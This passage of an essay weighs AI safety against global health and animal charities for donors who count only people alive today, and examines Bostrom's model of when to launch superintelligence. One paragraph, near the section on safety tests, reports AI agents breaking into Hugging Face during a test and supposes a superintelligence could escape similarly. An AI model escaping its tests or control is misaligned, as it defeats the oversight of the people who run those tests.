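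A tax that everyone pays can therefore be in everyone's interest even though nobody has a selfish reason to campaign for it. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists are well suited to campaign for it because they are willing to make sacrifices for other people. But Ruth could do it too if she cares about strangers alive today. If her efforts raised the chance that the government funds the programme by one in a million, she would save about five lives in expectation, and they would almost certainly not include her own children.

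## Whether AI safety beats other causes if future people do not count

Ruth has $1,000 to give away. She thinks some AI safety work is worth doing and that her government should pay for more of it, but she still has to compare AI safety with the best other charities before deciding where to give. GiveWell, which looks for programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, recommends four charities. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) lists costs per life saved ranging from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for bednets.

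This is a much harder test than the one governments use. A comment under *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that charities save lives for about a two-thousandth of the value of a statistical life.

### The break-even sum

If a top charity saves a life for about $5,000, it can save 200,000 lives with $1 billion. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so spending the $1 billion on AI safety would save more lives in expectation if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 200,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 0.0025 percentage points.

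The answer depends on the assumptions. Nets and vitamins mostly save young children, who have more life ahead of them than the average person. A two-year-old might live another 58 years, while Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated that people alive today have an average of 32.5 years left. Some AI catastrophes might also leave people alive, so preventing those wouldn't save lives.

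| Assumption | Cut in AI risk needed per $1 billion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The charity saves a life for $5,000 | 0.0025 |
| It saves a life for $3,500 | 0.0036 |
| It saves a life for $5,500 | 0.0023 |
| $5,000, counting years of life instead of lives | 0.0045 |
| $5,000, and half of AI catastrophes kill everyone | 0.005 |
| $5,000, and a tenth of them do | 0.025 |
| $3,500, counting years, and half kill everyone | 0.013 |

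Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, that $1 billion would reduce a 0.1% risk by a hundredth (0.001 percentage points), falls short of even the easiest of these. It works out to $12,500 per life saved, so on their estimate, AI safety is a worse buy than bednets if future people do not count. If the risk is 1% and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the cost falls to $1,250 per life, and at 10% it falls to $125.

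### A good buy, but not the best

Lewis wrote his essay because people often assumed that preventing extinction matters only on the total view. He supposed that the chance of extinction from all causes was 1% over the century, or 0.01% in each year, and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of one year's risk. From his model, he estimated an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

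As Lewis points out, that is cheap compared with extra health spending in rich countries. But saving a child's life for $5,000 and gaining 58 years works out to about $86 a year, which is roughly a hundred times cheaper. He concluded that preventing extinction is a good buy on a person-affecting view but probably not the best, and added that we should be suspicious if it came out best.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because $9,200 is an average of costs per year of life saved. For a donor who wants to save as many years as possible, the relevant figure is the average number of years saved, which Lewis gives as about 330,000 per $1 billion. That is about $3,000 per year of life, still about 35 times the cost per year of life from saving a child.

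Lewis's result also depends on a low yearly risk. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, a hundred times Lewis's figure. If $1 billion still cut one year's risk by a hundredth, the cost would fall from $3,000 to $30 per year of life, and AI safety would beat bednets. Lewis wrote that people who thought the risk much higher, or much easier to reduce, would mostly be disagreeing with him about facts, not population ethics.

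One commenter had worked on an earlier model that estimated a cost of about £2 per year of healthy life. It had almost the same number of years at stake as Lewis's model, about 245 billion. The results differed because the earlier model used a 7% risk by 2050 and a guess that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would reduce that risk by one percentage point. The commenter now thought £2 was too low by a factor of at least ten, and perhaps a hundred.

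### The 2022 comparison

In 2022, after Nanda and Alexander had argued that people alive today are reason enough to work on existential risk, another effective altruist tested the claim against other causes. It seemed too convenient that the same work should come first whether future people count equally or not at all. These were the resulting costs of saving one life, or doing as much good as saving one:

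| Cause | Cost per life, counting only current lives |
|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI safety | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Preventing extinction by pandemic | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

The AI figure is based on the assumption that spending $100 million a year for thirty years, or $3 billion in total, would cut a 10% risk by a hundredth, or 0.1 percentage points. That is thirteen times better than break-even. The pandemic figure is less reliable. The writer started with a published estimate of $104,000 per life, which was presented as conservative, and cut it to $1,000 to allow for optimism and for the smaller pandemics that the same work would prevent.

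AI safety comes out twelve times better than global health here, but the writer didn't treat this as a win because the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The writer concluded that reducing existential risk is competitive with the other causes if future people don't count, but that a strong preference for it may require counting them.

Most of the objections made the case for AI safety even weaker. The top row came from a proposal about what funders should be willing to pay for a given cut in risk, which doesn't show that anyone can deliver that cut at that price. Another reader noted that the calculations assumed everyone alive today would still be alive, and no older, when the catastrophe came. Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, was among those who doubted that money could reduce AI risk as easily as the writer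 assumed.

A commenter who had covered the question in a newsletter for the careers charity 80,000 Hours offered a simpler threshold: cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if it cost less than $234 billion. That figure implies that the charities save a life for about $3,000. At $5,000 per life, the threshold would be $400 billion. Since the world was then spending under $300 million a year on the most important work, the commenter thought $234 billion would probably be enough to achieve the reduction. The first percentage point might cost only $10 billion, but the next might cost $100 billion or more, making it at best about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. After allowing for this and for the weak evidence, the commenter thought that donors who cared only about people alive today would probably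 do better with GiveWell.

### Chickens

Animal welfare may be a stronger rival than bednets. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that factory farming affects around a trillion animals a year and that work on the problem receives a thousandth of the funding that global health does. The 2022 figure of $450 was based on the assumption that animal charities do ten times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's. That multiple depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's, and its source weighted animals by neuron count.

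Commenters thought this undervalued chickens. One had estimated that campaigns for better conditions on chicken farms do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities, on the unusual assumption that a chicken matters twice as much as a human. To match that, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to cut the risk of extinction by 25 percentage points, which is impossible if the risk is 10%. At the original estimate of ten times as much good, the work would have to cut the risk by 0.025 points.

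But a donor who doesn't count future people may have to exclude most of these chickens too. Farmed chickens live from about forty days to two years, and a campaign changes the conditions for flocks that haven't hatched yet. So on a view that counts only those already alive, such a campaign does almost no good. Ruth's view also counts people born in the next few decades, and if she extends it to animals, it includes chickens that hatch in that time.

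Counting animals can also change the value of preventing extinction. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that most animals probably have bad lives, so on person-affecting views the end of all life on Earth would be good. Few people would accept this as a reason to stop working on AI safety. Alexander, replying to the 2022 comparison, said that a normal person choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages wouldn't decide by adding up years of healthy life. That probably explains why people choose AI safety, but it doesn't show that AI safety does more good.

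### Newer estimates

By 2023, some people in the field thought progress in AI had settled the question. A programme officer at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) argued that people no longer had to accept longtermism, or even effective altruism, to make existential risk their priority. AI systems were outperforming people in many more areas than a decade earlier, and more experts were warning about them. Anyone who believed the risk was large and close had enough reason to work on it. *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* takes a similar view.

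Like Nanda's case, the officer's essay has no estimate of what a donation would achieve. The officer also acknowledged that the goals could diverge, for instance if the welfare of digital minds came to seem more important than keeping AI under control.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) estimates that a new AI safety researcher does as much good as someone who gives about $5 million a year to GiveWell. The first-year University of Pennsylvania student who published it was choosing between AI safety research and starting a company to give the profits away. The estimate counts about 90 billion people, of whom only eight billion are alive now. Counting only people alive now lowers the figure to roughly $450,000 a year, which is still more than nearly anyone can give.

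Few of the inputs are well supported. The student assumed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member of the group replied that its estimate was 25%, and that another forecast the essay cited, of when advanced AI would arrive, didn't exist. Correcting the risk estimate would make AI safety look much better, but the student now endorses the essay only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

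The essay also discounts GiveWell's charities because advanced AI might soon cure malaria, in which case the children they save would have been saved anyway. This seems wrong for donations made before the cure arrives, because a child who would have died of malaria in 2030 gains nothing from a cure in 2033. The opposite worry, that the world might end soon, is more reasonable. *How do effectiveness estimates change if everyone saved dies in 10 years?* examines how that would affect the estimates for health charities. If a bed net saves a two-year-old who then dies in an AI catastrophe ten years later, she gains ten years of life instead of 58. But a 10% chance of such a catastrophe lowers the value of the net by only about 8%.

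The most favourable of the new figures comes from a website that ranks wealthy donors by the expected effect of their giving. *Introducing Impact List* reports that AI existential risk is the most cost-effective cause on the site's default assumptions. A commenter says the site puts the cost of AI safety work at $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million cut in existential risk. If every such catastrophe killed everyone, that would be $150 per life saved, 33 times better than break-even.

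### Why nobody can measure what a grant buys

Researchers can give bed nets to some villages, withhold them from others for a while, and compare how many children die, but the results still need careful interpretation. GiveWell (2017) says that it doesn't take its own estimates literally, because many of the inputs are educated guesses. In 2011 it checked a published estimate for another health programme and found errors that had made the figure wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

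Researchers cannot measure the effect of AI safety work by comparing a village that received it with one that did not. Suppose a $1 billion programme lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.99%, four times the reduction needed to break even. To detect that difference reliably in an experiment, researchers would need more than a hundred million copies of the Earth with the programme and as many without it.

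Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities. The researcher Michael Dickens replied that no one could do it with anything like GiveWell's rigour. A very rough estimate is possible, but it needs invented inputs, and changing them changes the answer radically. Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before moving to AI safety grants, added that such estimates go out of date quickly. One of the studies GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, and in that time a line of safety research can become popular and then fall out of favour.

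Funders use several substitutes. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, makes rough estimates and investigates each opportunity. Austin Chen, who founded the grants platform Manifund, said that people in the field share impressions mainly by word of mouth, and that the big funders have little to gain from publishing their analyses. By April 2026 his group had published only one such analysis, of people who make YouTube videos on AI safety. Nanda suggested that evaluators state a set of assumptions about AI and estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve if they were true. That seems the most honest option, but it leaves the donor to choose the assumptions.

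It is even uncertain whether safety research helps or does harm. One commenter on the student's essay believed that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development.

Ruth has reason to mark down an estimate with so little evidence behind it. If she compares many rough estimates and picks the best, she will tend to pick one whose errors make it look better than it is. The 2022 estimate of $375 per life would only have to be too low by a factor of fourteen for AI safety to fall behind a charity that saves a life for $5,000. In a discussion under *Tom Barnes's quick takes*, a grant adviser at the Effective Institutions Project made the opposing case that GiveWell's results don't show that bednets beat everything else, because GiveWell set out to find the best causes among those with strong evidence. The adviser said that without that requirement many projects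 look competitive, and that preventing global catastrophes is hard to beat even over ten years, though the adviser's figures left out animals. Both points are fair, and Ruth still has to decide how much she minds the chance that her $1,000 achieves nothing.

### The next dollar

Ruth's decision depends on marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good that the next dollar would do. The first dollars in a field usually do more than later ones, and AI safety used to be short of money. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and what they will probably give in 2026. Coefficient Giving rises from $400 million to $1 billion, Longview from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. The total for the listed funders rises from about $550 million to about $1.8 billion. Many of the entries are guesses, and some money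 appears twice.

Much more philanthropic money may be coming. TNW reports a projection that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and staff of Anthropic hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion a year, only part of which would go to AI safety.

A rule in the student's essay shows how this could change the answer. The essay assumes that each doubling of all the research done so far removes 5% of the remaining risk. The table applies this rule to spending and assumes that every catastrophe kills everyone.

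| Risk from AI | Cost per life when $3 billion has been spent | $30 billion | $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $500 | $5,200 |
| 1% | $500 | $5,200 | $52,000 |
| 0.1% | $5,200 | $52,000 | $520,000 |

Under this rule, someone who puts the risk at 1% should prefer AI safety to bednets until the field has spent about $30 billion. That would take around sixteen years at the 2026 rate of spending, or about four at $7 billion a year. The 5% is a guess. If the true figure were 0.5%, every cost in the table would be ten times higher.

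Funding is also growing faster than the number of people who can use it. The student's essay cites figures from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, which show applications growing by 80% a year but the number of working researchers by only 25%. If funding triples while the workforce grows by a quarter, an extra dollar buys less and an extra skilled researcher is worth more. So Ruth might do best to keep her job testing models and give her $1,000 to a malaria charity.

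The alternatives to AI safety are also changing, because some money from AI goes to global health. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that the gift is about as large as everything GiveWell expects to grant this year. As the cheapest health programmes become fully funded, saving another life will cost more, so AI safety will need to do less good per dollar to compete.

### What astronomical stakes add

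Ana doesn't need most of these figures. With Greaves and MacAskill's most restrictive estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, $1 billion of AI safety work has to cut the risk by only 0.0000002 percentage points to beat the 200,000 lives that a health charity would save. That is 12,500 times less than Ruth requires. If the work helps at all, it almost certainly helps by more than that, so the ranking no longer depends on whether a life costs $3,500 or $5,500, or on whether a grant removes a hundredth of the risk or a thousandth. (She still has to answer the objections to relying on tiny probabilities.)

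Ana would also keep giving for longer than Ruth. At a 1% risk, Ruth would switch to bednets once the field had spent about $30 billion, but on the same rule Ana would continue past $300 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?* similarly argues that longtermists and others can back the same projects while cheap ones remain, but that their recommendations may differ after a few decades.

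A donor can reach Ana's ranking while counting far fewer than 10¹⁴ future people. The commenter with the $234 billion threshold thought existential risk would clearly come first for anyone who valued future generations at ten to a hundred times the present one. A parent who cares about each of the next ten generations as much as her own already gives them ten times the weight of the present one. Under the table's rule, that weight raises the switching point at a 1% risk from $30 billion to about $300 billion.

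Counting future people also raises the value of preventing pandemics. It therefore strengthens the case for AI safety over pandemic prevention only to the extent that an engineered pandemic is more likely than an AI catastrophe to leave survivors.

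## When people alive today gain from faster AI

Making advanced AI safer can delay it, and some people alive today will die before it arrives. If it could have cured them, the delay will have caused their deaths.

Bostrom raised this problem near the end of his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, where he asked what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. If nobody alive today will live to see humanity settle space, extinction is bad on this view because it cuts existing people's lives short. At an average loss of perhaps 40 years each, the six billion people then alive would lose 240 billion years of life. Bostrom called this a large disaster, but in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be very important, but it would not automatically come first.

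He then considered the possibility that new technology will halt ageing and let some people alive today live far longer. He thought it unwarranted to put the chance of this below about 1%, because technological forecasts are so unreliable. A person who lived for billions of years with greatly expanded abilities might gain an astronomical amount, so even a 1% chance could matter more than the 40 years. An argument about people who already exist can therefore also depend on astronomical value, and it is then open to the objections to relying on small probabilities.

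But people alive today get that value only if they live until the technology arrives. On the total view, little is lost if humanity reaches space a century late, because other people will live there instead. Someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people alive today will die of old age first. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view should care about speed as well as safety, but he didn't work out how much.

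### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if only people alive today count. Critics of AI companies often compare them to someone playing Russian roulette with the whole species. Bostrom objects that a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He prefers to compare humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

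His simplest model has two options, launching now or never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

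(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 97%.

The acceptable risk depends on how much life the AI would add. If it raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, launching would be worth it at any risk below 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67%. The 97% limit therefore depends mainly on a forecast that medicine will stop ageing, which nobody has yet shown to be possible.

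### How long to wait

Hardly anyone has to choose between launching AI today and never launching it, so Bostrom next lets the launch date vary. He assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. He also assumes that everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year until launch, and a 1 in 1,400 chance each year after a successful launch.

Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. These effects balance when the risk has fallen to

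(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (about 0.105 if it removes 10% of the remaining risk each year). With these numbers, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to 19%. The waiting times below are calculated from Bostrom's formula.

| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
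|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, launching today gives people an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910, even though a fifth of them die before the launch. The best wait is short when safety work is fast, because most of the risk is soon removed. It is also short when safety work is slow, unless the risk is very high, because waiting lowers the risk so little. If the risk is above 97% and never falls, it is best never to launch.

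But the best date for people alive today can still be very dangerous. In this example, going ahead on that date carries a 19% chance of killing everyone. Ana would want to wait much longer.

### Five months or ten million years

Bostrom estimated in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years. His 2026 paper doesn't give a comparable figure, but we can calculate one for people alive today. If 1 in 40 of them dies each year, 1% die during a wait of 0.4 years. When the risk from AI is already small, a one-point cut is therefore worth a wait of about five months. If the risk is 50%, the cut is worth a wait of about ten months, because the people who die waiting would have had only an even chance of surviving the launch.

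Both of these figures need correcting. The 10 million years leaves out the other dangers humanity would face while waiting for safe AI. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that a delay lowers total existential risk if AI is dangerous compared with the other threats, and raises it otherwise. If safe AI would end those other threats, which come to about 6% per century on Ord's figures, then on the total view cutting AI risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to about 17 years.

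Five months is too short a wait, because an annual death rate of 1 in 40 is too high for the next few years. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 1 person in 130. He uses 1 in 40 because it gives the right average remaining lifespan, but most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. At the actual death rate, a one-point cut in risk justifies a wait of up to about 15 months.

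| Whose loss we count, and what waiting costs | Wait worth accepting for a one-point cut in AI risk |
|---|---|
| Total view, delayed space settlement only | 10 million years |
| Total view, other existential risks of 6% per century | 17 years |
| People alive today, 1 in 130 dying each year | 15 months |
| People alive today, 1 in 40 dying each year | 5 months |

The death rate also affects the larger result. With 1 in 130 dying each year and safety work removing 10% of the risk, the level at which to launch falls from 19% to about 6%. (It would rise again as today's population aged.)

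Ruth can now tell the parliamentary committee that someone who cares only about people alive today, and who expects AI to stop ageing, should usually oppose the fifty-year halt. Suppose the halt removed all the risk from AI. In Bostrom's model, 71% of people alive today would die before it ended, and the average person would live about 430 more years. Launching now would give them more than that unless the risk was above 69%. If half of today's people survived the halt, which is more realistic, that threshold would be about 47%.

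Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk of launching AI against the other risks that build up while we wait, from humanity's perspective. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thought that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

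Bostrom then considers other factors that might change the best date. People who care less about years in the distant future have less reason to hurry towards a very long life. They have more reason to hurry if AI makes life better as well as longer. Most people also value each extra year less as their lives get longer. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom accounts for this with a figure from health economics that makes a life about 1.67 times as valuable when its length doubles.

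The next table adds these one at a time, again using his formulas. Safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | Best wait if the risk is 50% | Best wait if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 8 months |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 11.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | launch now |
| Also, extra years have diminishing value | 8.4 years | 1.1 years |

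Making life after launch even better has little further effect. Even if that life were infinitely good, a person in this model would still wait whenever the risk was above about 34%, because safety work would raise their chance of reaching it at a faster rate than ageing and impatience reduced its value.

The correction for the diminishing value of extra years of life is also mild. Without discounting, it lowers the highest acceptable chance of death in the simplest model from 97% to about 93%. Many people would refuse a gamble with a far smaller chance of death, perhaps because they value extra centuries much less than Bostrom assumes or care about something his models leave out.

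### Hurry first, pause later

Safety research may progress unevenly. Researchers today can study only the forerunners of superintelligence. Once they have a system that is nearly ready to launch, they can test it directly and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. In his scenarios, safety work first removes risk at a rate of 70% a year, then at 25%, then at 5% or 10%, and finally at 2%.

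Suppose the 70% rate lasts four months and the 25% rate lasts a year. A system that starts with a 20% risk would have a 13% risk after four months and a 10% risk after sixteen. By the rule in the basic model, people should launch it after sixteen months, when progress slows to 5%. If the initial risk were 5%, they should launch after four months.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the necessary capability quickly and then be ready to pause before releasing the system widely. If they could also choose how fast to get there, in many of his scenarios they should go faster than they otherwise would. In one example, the capability would normally arrive in five years, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

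He also models safety tests. The developers start with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. They run a test each time safety work has removed a fifth of the remaining risk, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. By the first test, the average risk across the seven levels is 40%. A pass lowers their estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. They can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which is better than choosing a date in advance.

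This is sensible advice if the developers will stop. A company with a finished system worth trillions of dollars might ignore a failed test, especially with a rival close behind. Testing can also be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. If a nearly finished superintelligence could escape the same way, most of the risk would come before the pause, and hurrying to that stage would be a mistake.

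### Ruth's children and Ruth's mother

People alive today differ in how much they gain from faster AI. Ruth's two children have much more to gain from waiting than their grandmother does. Suppose Ruth's mother has a 5% chance of dying this year. That is about one percentage point every ten weeks, so a one-point cut in AI risk is worth only about ten weeks of delay to her. For a healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% yearly risk of death, the same cut is worth about 14 years of delay.

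People who are poor or miserable also have more reason to accept the gamble, because they have less to lose and may gain more. Some moral theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom thinks these theories favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick can't wait for better odds. He argues that this also holds for poorer countries, because their people, though younger, have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

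This depends on what makes someone badly off. Someone might think that dying before about 70 is a tragedy, but that living much longer adds little. Priority would then go to the young, who haven't yet had a full life and could lose the chance in a hasty launch, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are often ill and lonely. Even so, many want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. If AI could restore youth, he sees no reason why extra years should lose their value after 70.

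Grandparents might accept a delay in AI for the sake of their grandchildren, but grandchildren might want AI sooner for the sake of their grandparents. Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out.

### Economic growth and medical progress

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but could cause extinction in any year. How long it should run depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept a much larger total risk of extinction.

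A simplified calculation shows how much risk higher incomes could justify. Jones's later paper on safety spending values a life at about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years' worth for each of the 40 remaining years. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, a tenfold rise in income lifts the value of a year from 4.5 to 6.8, which would justify a one-time risk of death of up to 34%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the value of a year can never exceed 5.5, so no amount of growth would justify a risk above 18%. Longer lives avoid this limit by adding more years to enjoy, which is why the case for speed relies more on medical advances than on higher incomes.

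In January 2026, Matthew Barnett, a critic of AI pauses, cited medical progress as one reason to accelerate AI. Another supporter of faster AI compared a government that stops AI companies from speeding up medicine to someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation.

A commenter replied that failing to speed up a cure isn't the same as harming someone. A scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered a cure hasn't harmed the patients who die without it. This distinction may affect whom we blame, but a patient who dies during a pause loses just as much whether or not we call it harm. A better objection is that the surgeon's operation endangers only the patient, while an AI launch endangers everyone. The supporter who made the comparison accepted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

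### A deal that kills 97% of people

In Bostrom's models, the risk figure can mean either the chance that launching kills everyone or the share of humanity that it kills. One critic used this to describe a deal that would extend the lives of 3% of people to 1,400 years by killing the other 97%. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, as it would if launching had a 97% chance of killing everyone, but hardly anyone would find this deal acceptable.

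The critic then added a small concern for future generations. The 3% who survived the massacre could have children and rebuild, but nobody could after extinction. So anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer the massacre to the gamble, and if the massacre is horrible, the gamble must be too.

Bostrom answered that his simplest model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. He also pointed out that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the same number die. In the massacre, some people would get 1,400 years and others nothing, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes.

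These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they don't fully answer the critic. The more careful models can also imply that large risks are worth taking. A 19% chance of killing everyone means 1.5 billion expected deaths, and killing 1.5 billion people to extend the lives of the rest would still be monstrous. The comparison shows that few people would choose a policy only because it raised average life expectancy.

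### What living people want

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences. He is 58 and cares about future generations, so on a view that respects what living people want, those generations matter through him. If someone asked an ordinary person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects that the answer would not be 95%, 20% or even 1%. (He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of most of humanity.)

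His guess is plausible. To refuse a 1% risk for selfish reasons, a person would have to think living another 1,400 years was barely better than living another 40. More likely, people who refuse also care about their children, or about humanity continuing after they die.

In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said that governments aren't guided by the distant future either. They spend much less on nuclear waste and preventing climate change than on benefits for people alive now, and voters care relatively little even about living people in other countries. His critics answered that giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none. They are right, and a small amount of concern for future people can change the best date considerably.

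One critic tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%, while their life expectancy would drop only from 910 years to 820. A parent who wants her family line to continue could easily accept this without thinking about trillions of people in space.

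Bostrom says he doesn't believe that only existing people's interests matter. He treats the person-affecting view as one part of a larger moral outlook and leaves the total view for later work. Häggström thinks Bostrom can disown the reckless conclusions by calling them mere calculations, but is still responsible for choosing to publish the person-affecting half first. Philosophers often work out what a view implies without endorsing it, but Bostrom also writes, without limiting the claim to the person-affecting view, that surgery is the appropriate comparison and Russian roulette is not. A politician reading quickly could easily miss the assumptions behind that claim.

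### Longer lives without superintelligence

People might also live much longer without superintelligence if ordinary medical research slowed ageing, perhaps with the help of much weaker and safer AI systems. Bostrom agrees that this would make a longer wait worthwhile. He says that if everyone expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching superintelligence. About as many people would then die during the wait as die now in less than ten years.

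Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to greatly extend lives without superintelligence, and several critics think he should have. Suppose there is a 20% chance that medicine will give people 1,400 years anyway, as long as AI doesn't kill them first. Their life expectancy without superintelligence is then about 312 years instead of 40. In the simplest model, the highest risk of AI killing everyone at which building superintelligence still raises life expectancy falls from 97% to 78%. Critics also mention preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later technology could revive them. Bostrom thinks present methods might work, but hardly anyone uses them. He says progress against ageing has been slow, but AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrives, which he counts as another reason to pause late.

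His models also assume that a successful launch helps everyone and that the worst possible outcome is death. If only a tenth of people received the treatment, the average person would gain far less, although the limit in the simplest model would still be about 77%. The possibility of an outcome worse than death could matter more. For example, a dictator who controlled superintelligence might keep people alive in misery for centuries. Anyone who takes that danger seriously should want to wait longer than the times in the tables.

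### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom says that his results "do not on their own imply" a particular policy, because nobody can simply choose the launch date. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. AI work could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, and AI could then advance suddenly when it ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

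Bostrom is least worried about a leading company that uses its head start to run extra tests, since its pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks any such lead is now a few months at most. A government ban could last longer, but might exempt the armed forces. An international ban could close that gap if inspectors could enforce it, but it would leave nowhere for AI development to continue, and the system that enforced it might become oppressive. He thinks a short-term agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs might avoid some of these problems.

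This makes a long halt harder to defend on near-term grounds, but it doesn't count against a short pause to run a specific set of tests. It also doesn't justify the present pace of development, which depends more on competition and profit than on anyone's calculation of how many deaths a delay would cause.

### Safety work that takes no extra time

Much safety work doesn't require delaying AI. Engineers can seal off test machines or study how a model reaches its answers while other teams keep developing AI. In Bostrom's model, such work speeds up safety progress, which benefits people whether or not they want an early launch. In the example with a 50% risk, if extra research removes 20% of the remaining risk each year instead of 10%, the best wait falls from 9.4 years to 7.3, the risk at launch falls from 19% to 10%, and life expectancy rises from 910 years to about 1,060. Ruth's mother should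 therefore want more money for safety research even if she opposes every proposal for a pause.

The exception is Binder's suggestion that sharing safety techniques with selfish people may not always reduce existential risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, a developer who faced a fixed 98% risk of extinction would never launch. If a new technique lowered the risk to 90%, launching would become worthwhile, and the chance that AI killed everyone would rise from zero to 90%.

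## Reasons that rest on neither self-interest nor vast numbers

Samir, who works on the same team as Ana and Ruth, has no children and doesn't believe that people who never come to exist lose anything. He still thinks the end of humanity would be worse than the deaths alone would make it. Several philosophers have tried to explain what could justify this view.

### Is the end of humanity an extra loss?

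Parfit compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and argues that killing the last 1% matters more than killing the first 99%. Someone who counts only deaths will disagree, because the last 1% of eight billion people is only 80 million.

Parfit's example changes both the number of deaths and whether anyone survives. Another thought experiment keeps the deaths equal by having a catastrophe kill ten billion people in each of two worlds. World A had eleven billion people, so a billion survive, while World B had ten billion, so nobody does.

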